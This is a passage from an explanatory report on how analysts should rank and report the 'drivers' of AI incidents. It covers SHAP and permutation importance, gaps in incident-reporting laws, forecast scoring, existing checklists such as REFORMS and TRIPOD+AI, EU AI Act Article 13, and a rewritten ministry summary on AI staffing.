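However, both figures in the new estimate rely on OpenAI's data about its own users, extended to every chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues calculate the number of harmful responses by multiplying the number of conversations by the rate at which OpenAI's models responded badly in its own tests. They put that rate at 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of the year. The improvement in harm per use comes entirely from this drop, so the trend could be much weaker if other companies' chatbots improved less.

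To express the uncertainty, they draw many random values around each estimate and classify every draw. Of these draws, 58.6% were mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. The percentages are rough because the harm and exposure figures are drawn independently, although one was calculated from the other.

A question is also unclassifiable if the plausible range for harm or exposure spans more than a hundredfold, or if the experts cannot agree on a range. Two of their other cases, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, were unclassifiable. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by using a denominator that they call weak. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and most failed attempts go unreported. All three cases belong to malicious misuse, the domain that the hackathon team ranked first. An importance ranking has no "unclassifiable" category, because the software gives every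 feature a score and a rank.

Abstaining has a drawback, since a regulator may have to act anyway. But an "unclassifiable" result shows which figure is missing, and a government can sometimes obtain it, for example by running a survey or asking companies for usage data.

### Gaps in mandatory reporting

Better records would help, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no AI reporting scheme yet operates on a wide scale. Current reporting laws are narrow.

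The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines for high-risk systems as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. Mengesha and colleagues add that the reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them.

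California's SB 53 applies to only a handful of developers of the most advanced models and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not require the reports to be public. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition and applies from 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports.

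These definitions would each distort a ranking in a different way. The European one covers harm that has occurred but not near misses, the AI Incident Database includes near misses, and California counts some events that only increase risk. If an analyst pooled the three sources, the source of a report would predict its severity, and any feature that differs between the sources could get a higher importance score as a result. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which other high-risk industries collect routinely. Such records would let analysts compare failures that caused harm with similar ones that did not.

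California's self-driving rules are useful to researchers because companies must report their miles as well as their collisions, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. Reports of serious incidents, however complete, count the incidents without measuring how much the system was used.

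## How to report a ranking of drivers

An analyst can prevent many of these misreadings by publishing a few more things with the ranking, such as the correlations between features and a causal graph. The correlations take minutes to produce, but the causal graph requires talking with people who know the subject.

### The checklist

1. Say which question the ranking answers: what the model uses, what each feature adds to prediction, or what would happen if a policy changed the feature. Researchers often leave this out. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, on the project website *REFORMS*, cite a review of the quantitative papers that a top sociology journal published in 2018. None of them defined the quantity they were estimating in enough detail.

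2. Give the model's accuracy on new data, next to a simple baseline, before any ranking. If the model barely beats the average, the ranking describes noise. Accuracy that looks too good is also a warning. In *reforms* (2023), Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues describe a sepsis model that the company Epic released to US hospitals. One of its features was whether the patient had a prescription for antibiotics, which doctors typically write after they diagnose sepsis. An importance ranking could easily have put antibiotics near the top.

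3. Show the correlations, and score correlated features as a group. With SHAP, the analyst should add up the group's signed values for each case, and only then take absolute values and average them. Two of the near-equal staffing models, 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 and 1.5·X1 − 0.5·X2, show why. Adding the two features' mean absolute scores gives the group 0.80 in the first model and 1.60 in the second, where the features push in opposite directions. Adding the signed values first gives 0.78 and 0.86.

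4. Use at least two scores that answer different questions, such as ordinary permutation importance for what the model uses and drop-and-refit for what a feature adds. A large gap between them usually means that features share information. Agreement says nothing about causes. If the staffing analyst has no data on AI use, staff numbers come first on both scores (1.62 and 0.81), whether or not hiring has any effect.

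5. Retrain the model on resampled data with different seeds, then report a range of ranks for each feature and any ties. "Between first and third" is less satisfying than "second", but it stops a ministry from building a programme on an order that next year's model may reverse. The report should also say what varied between the models, because changing the seed alone leaves out the uncertainty from the sample.

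6. Name the assumed causal graph and the plausible confounders, including any that nobody measured. Sensitivity analysis can then show how strong a hidden one would have to be.

7. Say which features a policy could change, and through which policy. The other features may still belong in the model, but they shouldn't appear in a list of options.

8. Explain how cases got into the data. Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to note where a measured outcome differs from the thing they care about, as recorded incidents differ from harm. They also warn that when the data come from an unrepresentative source, a larger sample narrows the confidence intervals without reducing the bias.

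### Extra items for forecasts

A forecast of incident counts should separate growth in use from growth in harm per use, and give the evidence for each. Mengesha and colleagues grade such evidence in four tiers: direct measurement by an authoritative source, an estimate pieced together from partial sources, a range from experts, and abstention. Confidence in the result should match the weaker grade, so a careful count of incidents can't make up for a guess about use.

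Editors keep adding old cases, so each count should come with its extraction date and an estimate of how many incidents are still missing.

The baseline needs as much care as the model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a new method can look good simply because the researchers put less work into the one they compared it with. For yearly incident counts, a reasonable first baseline extends the recent average or growth rate.

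The years in the final test must not be used to build or tune the model. Splitting a time series at random breaks this rule because the model trains on years that come after the ones it predicts. An analyst could fit a model to counts up to 2022, adjust it on 2023, and then forecast 2024 and 2025 once. Two years are still a weak test, and the analyst should say so in the report. Even if three 90% intervals were correctly calibrated and independent, all three would contain the actual results only about 73% of the time.

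Finally, the analyst should commit to scoring the forecast later, naming the database, the definition and the date of the count. The interval score is a standard way to do this. For a 90% interval it is

score = width of the interval + 20 × distance by which the result falls outside it

and lower is better. Suppose the count turns out to be 362. An interval of 280 to 330 scores 50 + 20 × 32 = 690, and one of 220 to 420 scores 200. Had the count been 300, the scores would have been 50 and 200. A narrow interval pays off only if it is right, and a forecaster who knows that a score is coming has a reason not to exaggerate.

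### What existing standards require

The REFORMS checklist has 32 items for any science that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has a 27-item checklist for medical prediction models. Both cover accuracy well. REFORMS includes items on baselines, leakage and uncertainty, and TRIPOD+AI requires confidence intervals for performance, including in key subgroups. Neither main checklist has an item on importance scores or causal wording.

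Part of the reason is that Kapoor and colleagues exclude explanatory modelling, which uses traditional statistics to try to understand a phenomenon, because its errors are subtly different. A ranking of drivers uses machine learning to explain, so it falls between that category and the work they cover. The staffing analyst could fill in all 32 items honestly and still recommend a hiring freeze.

Some items in reporting checklists would help indirectly. REFORMS asks researchers to justify why each feature is legitimate for the task and to state where they don't expect their findings to hold. TRIPOD+AI requires them to report when each feature was measured, which helps readers spot features that are consequences of the outcome. It also requires them to describe the model in enough detail for others to evaluate it.

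Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, try to fill the gap for medicine. They state that SHAP values are not evidence of causal effects. They recommend repeating the SHAP analysis over 1,000 resamples or several seeds, and rejecting models whose top features change rank substantially. They give no threshold for "substantially" and don't say whether the analyst must retrain the model on each resample. Without retraining, the test would miss most of the instability.

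They also propose a "causal plausibility" check, which a model fails if its explanations rest mainly on features with no plausible mechanism. The check can reject a useful model, because a proxy with no effect of its own may be an excellent predictor, which is all that some decisions need. It can also pass a model when the plausible mechanism runs from the outcome to the feature. Their example is a model that predicts *E. coli* infection from the records of 52,554 intensive-care patients, with sepsis among its top five features. The link is medically plausible, but sepsis is a reaction to infection, so the infection may have caused it.

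Zhang and colleagues say that their advice on explanations matches two TRIPOD+AI items, but in the main checklist one of those items is about measuring performance and the other is about fairness. A researcher could satisfy both without checking an importance score.

British government analysts work under more general rules. *The AQuA Book* (2025), from the UK Government Analysis Function, distinguishes descriptive models (what is?), predictive models (what might be?) and prescriptive models (what should be done if?). The staffing model is predictive, but the hiring freeze relies on it as if it were prescriptive. The book's general chapters don't mention importance scores, but following several of their rules would expose that mistake. Someone independent of the analyst must check the work, and the checks should cover both errors and whether the analysis suits its purpose. A model reused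 for a new purpose may need fresh validation.

The Government Analysis Function also describes an assumptions log, which records each assumption, its effect and reliability, the reason for it and who signed it off. This log is a good place to record the causal graph. The staffing entry might read: "Hiring follows AI use. If hiring comes first instead, a cut of one standard deviation in staff would lower incidents by 0.9 instead of 0. Evidence: none." An official asked to sign that would probably want a trial first. The 2026 edition of the Magenta Book, the UK Treasury's guide to evaluation, has a new annex on this kind of work, which Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes 'significantly revised' Magenta Book* describes as a "test and learn" approach, in which officials adapt a policy before a full assessment of its impact.

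| Guidance | Accuracy | Stability of a ranking | Causal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFORMS, by Kapoor and colleagues | Baselines and uncertainty estimates | No item | No item |
| TRIPOD+AI, by Collins and colleagues | Confidence intervals, including for subgroups | No item in the main checklist | No item in the main checklist |
| AQuA Book, by the Government Analysis Function | General duty to manage and communicate uncertainty | No specific rule in the general chapters | Analysis must suit its purpose |
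| Ten considerations, by Zhang and colleagues | Confidence intervals, calibration and clinical usefulness | Repeat SHAP over resamples or seeds | SHAP is not causal evidence; check plausibility |

### A ready-made disclosure

*The Attribution Impossibility* offers wording that an analyst can paste into a report. One template names the correlated features, gives the estimated rate at which their order flips between seeds, and says they "should be interpreted as interchangeable contributors". It then states that the order between groups is stable. A second template reports the group's total score and its percentage of all importance. Both are much more informative than a bare ranking, and the analyst has to measure these quantities to fill in the blanks.

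Three parts of it need changing before it could accompany policy advice, and the most serious is the word "interchangeable". Two features can be interchangeable for prediction even if only one affects the outcome. A minister who read that AI use and AI staff were interchangeable might cut whichever was cheaper. It would be safer to write that the data are not enough to rank the two features, and that their effects may differ.

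The promise of stability between groups is also too strong. The template uses the same 1.96 threshold as DASH, and with 25 models a difference of only 0.39 standard deviations is enough to pass. At that difference, a single retrained model would reverse the order about 35% of the time if the differences are normally distributed. The test supports a statement about the average of 25 models, and the disclosure should make that clear.

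The accompanying workflow starts with a quick screen of one model, based on how often its trees split on each feature. If the screen flags nothing, the paper treats that model's SHAP ranking as reliable. On the breast cancer data, 94% of the feature pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs. A clean screen is therefore weak evidence of stability, and an analyst with time to retrain should do so anyway.

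### Does the EU's AI Act require such a disclosure?

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to tell deployers, the organisations that use the systems, about certain known or foreseeable circumstances. The paper argues that these include unstable rankings, citing point (3)(b)(ii), and concludes that any provider who uses correlated features and does not disclose the instability is potentially breaking the law. It adds that this is the researchers' own interpretation, which no regulator has reviewed.

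The citation doesn't support the claim. Point (ii), in the July 2026 consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, concerns circumstances that may affect a system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Models with almost the same accuracy can rank features differently, so an unstable ranking needn't affect accuracy. An argument from robustness is possible, but the paper would have to make it.

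Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights come under point (iii), which covers circumstances related to the use of the system. An unstable ranking could qualify if people act on it. For example, if a bank's system gives income as the main reason for refusing a loan, and a retrained copy would have given debt, the applicant may spend a year fixing the wrong problem. A ranking left unread in a technical file would be much harder to fit under this point.

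Points (iv) and (vii) support the argument better. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output (iv), and must help deployers interpret that output (vii). A provider that supplies SHAP rankings as explanations therefore has good reason to disclose that the rankings change with retraining. That duty would be narrower than the one the paper proposes, since many systems have correlated features but don't supply rankings. In the paper's loan data, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, so correlation alone is also a poor trigger for disclosure.

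None of this would cover the staffing report, because Article 13 governs the instructions that accompany a high-risk AI system, and a ministry's one-off study of which features predict incidents is not such a system. For most policy rankings, good disclosure depends on professional standards and on whoever commissions the work.

### Do readers notice caveats?

Caveats can turn into boilerplate that analysts paste in and readers skip. The broadband paper said that SHAP values were not causal but still called a group of areas "Affordability-Limited". A longer checklist could make this worse by giving analysts more sentences to copy.

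Experiments suggest that an analyst can report a driver's rank as "between first and third" without losing much of readers' trust or interest. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People who read about the uncertainty of a figure saw it as less certain, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was put in words instead of numbers. Bott and colleagues (2019) studied news stories about science and stated their result in the title, *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*.

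Causal wording is harder to get right. Adams and colleagues (2017) had people judge how strongly different headlines implied a cause, in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*. Readers took "makes" and "increases" as the most causal, and "can increase" as weaker, but they did not consistently distinguish "might cause" from "linked to" or "associated with". So if an analyst replaces "staff numbers drive incidents" with "staff numbers are associated with incidents", the new sentence is correct, but many readers will take it to mean "staff numbers might cause incidents". It is better to name the other explanation for the association and say what the policy would do if that explanation were true.

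These studies tested ordinary readers on news and general facts, and a minister's situation is different. Officials shorten a report into a summary, then into a line for a speech, and drop a caveat on page 40 along the way. The qualification should therefore be in the same sentence as the claim, and the claim should still be true if somebody deletes the qualification. "Sectors with more AI staff record more incidents" meets this standard, but "AI staff are the top driver, although this may not be causal" does not, because deleting the qualification leaves a causal claim that may be false.

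A caveat should also be specific to the study. Instead of "Correlation is not causation", which applies to any study, the caveat here could be "Nobody measured how much AI each sector uses", so that readers know what data to ask for.

Charts need the same caution. In the fraud-detection experiment described earlier, explanations made reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. A bar chart of importance scores on the first page could well have the same effect on a minister, even with a cautionary note underneath.

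### The staffing summary, rewritten

Here is the misleading summary as a ministry might receive it, from an analyst who has no data on AI use:

"Our machine-learning analysis identified the key drivers of AI incidents. The number of AI staff has by far the largest impact. Governments should slow AI hiring in high-risk sectors to reduce incidents."

A corrected version, from the same data and the same model:

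"This analysis does not support a freeze on AI hiring. Sectors with more AI staff record more AI incidents, but staff numbers may only reflect how much AI a sector uses, which nobody has measured. If so, a freeze would prevent no incidents and leave fewer people to manage the systems. If hiring itself leads to more AI use, a freeze could help. A trial freeze in randomly chosen sectors would show which explanation is right. Meanwhile, the model's predictions can help in deciding where to station incident-response teams. On new sectors, its typical error was 23% smaller than that of always predicting the average. It predicts recorded incidents, which depend on press attention as well as on harm."

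| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The advice comes first and no longer recommends a freeze | Someone who reads one sentence should get the right decision |
| "Record more" replaces "drivers" and "impact" | The data show a pattern across sectors, with no evidence that changing staff numbers would change incidents |
| AI use appears by name as a possible confounder, with its consequence | The minister can see how a freeze might fail |
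| The summary includes the case in which a freeze works | Otherwise the minister might conclude that hiring has no effect, which is also unknown |
| It proposes a trial | More data of the same kind could not settle the question |
| It suggests stationing response teams | This decision needs only a prediction, so the model is good enough for it |
| It gives accuracy against a baseline | The minister can judge how much to rely on the model |
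| It says "recorded incidents" | Some of the differences between sectors may come from reporting |

The 23% accuracy figure compares root mean squared errors, 1.09 for the model against 1.41 for the baseline. An analyst could also honestly report that the model's mean squared error is 40% lower (1.19 against 2.00), but squaring exaggerates the difference for anyone who thinks of error as the size of a typical miss.

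The ranking is now in an annex, with the scores, rank ranges, correlations and causal graph. The minister doesn't need the ranking, because none of the decisions in the summary depends on which feature came second.

If the ministry then pays for a survey of AI use, the summary could truthfully include the sentence "Among sectors that use the same amount of AI, those with more AI staff record no more incidents." But a reader would probably conclude that hiring is harmless, which is wrong if hiring leads to more AI use. The summary would still need both explanations and the trial.
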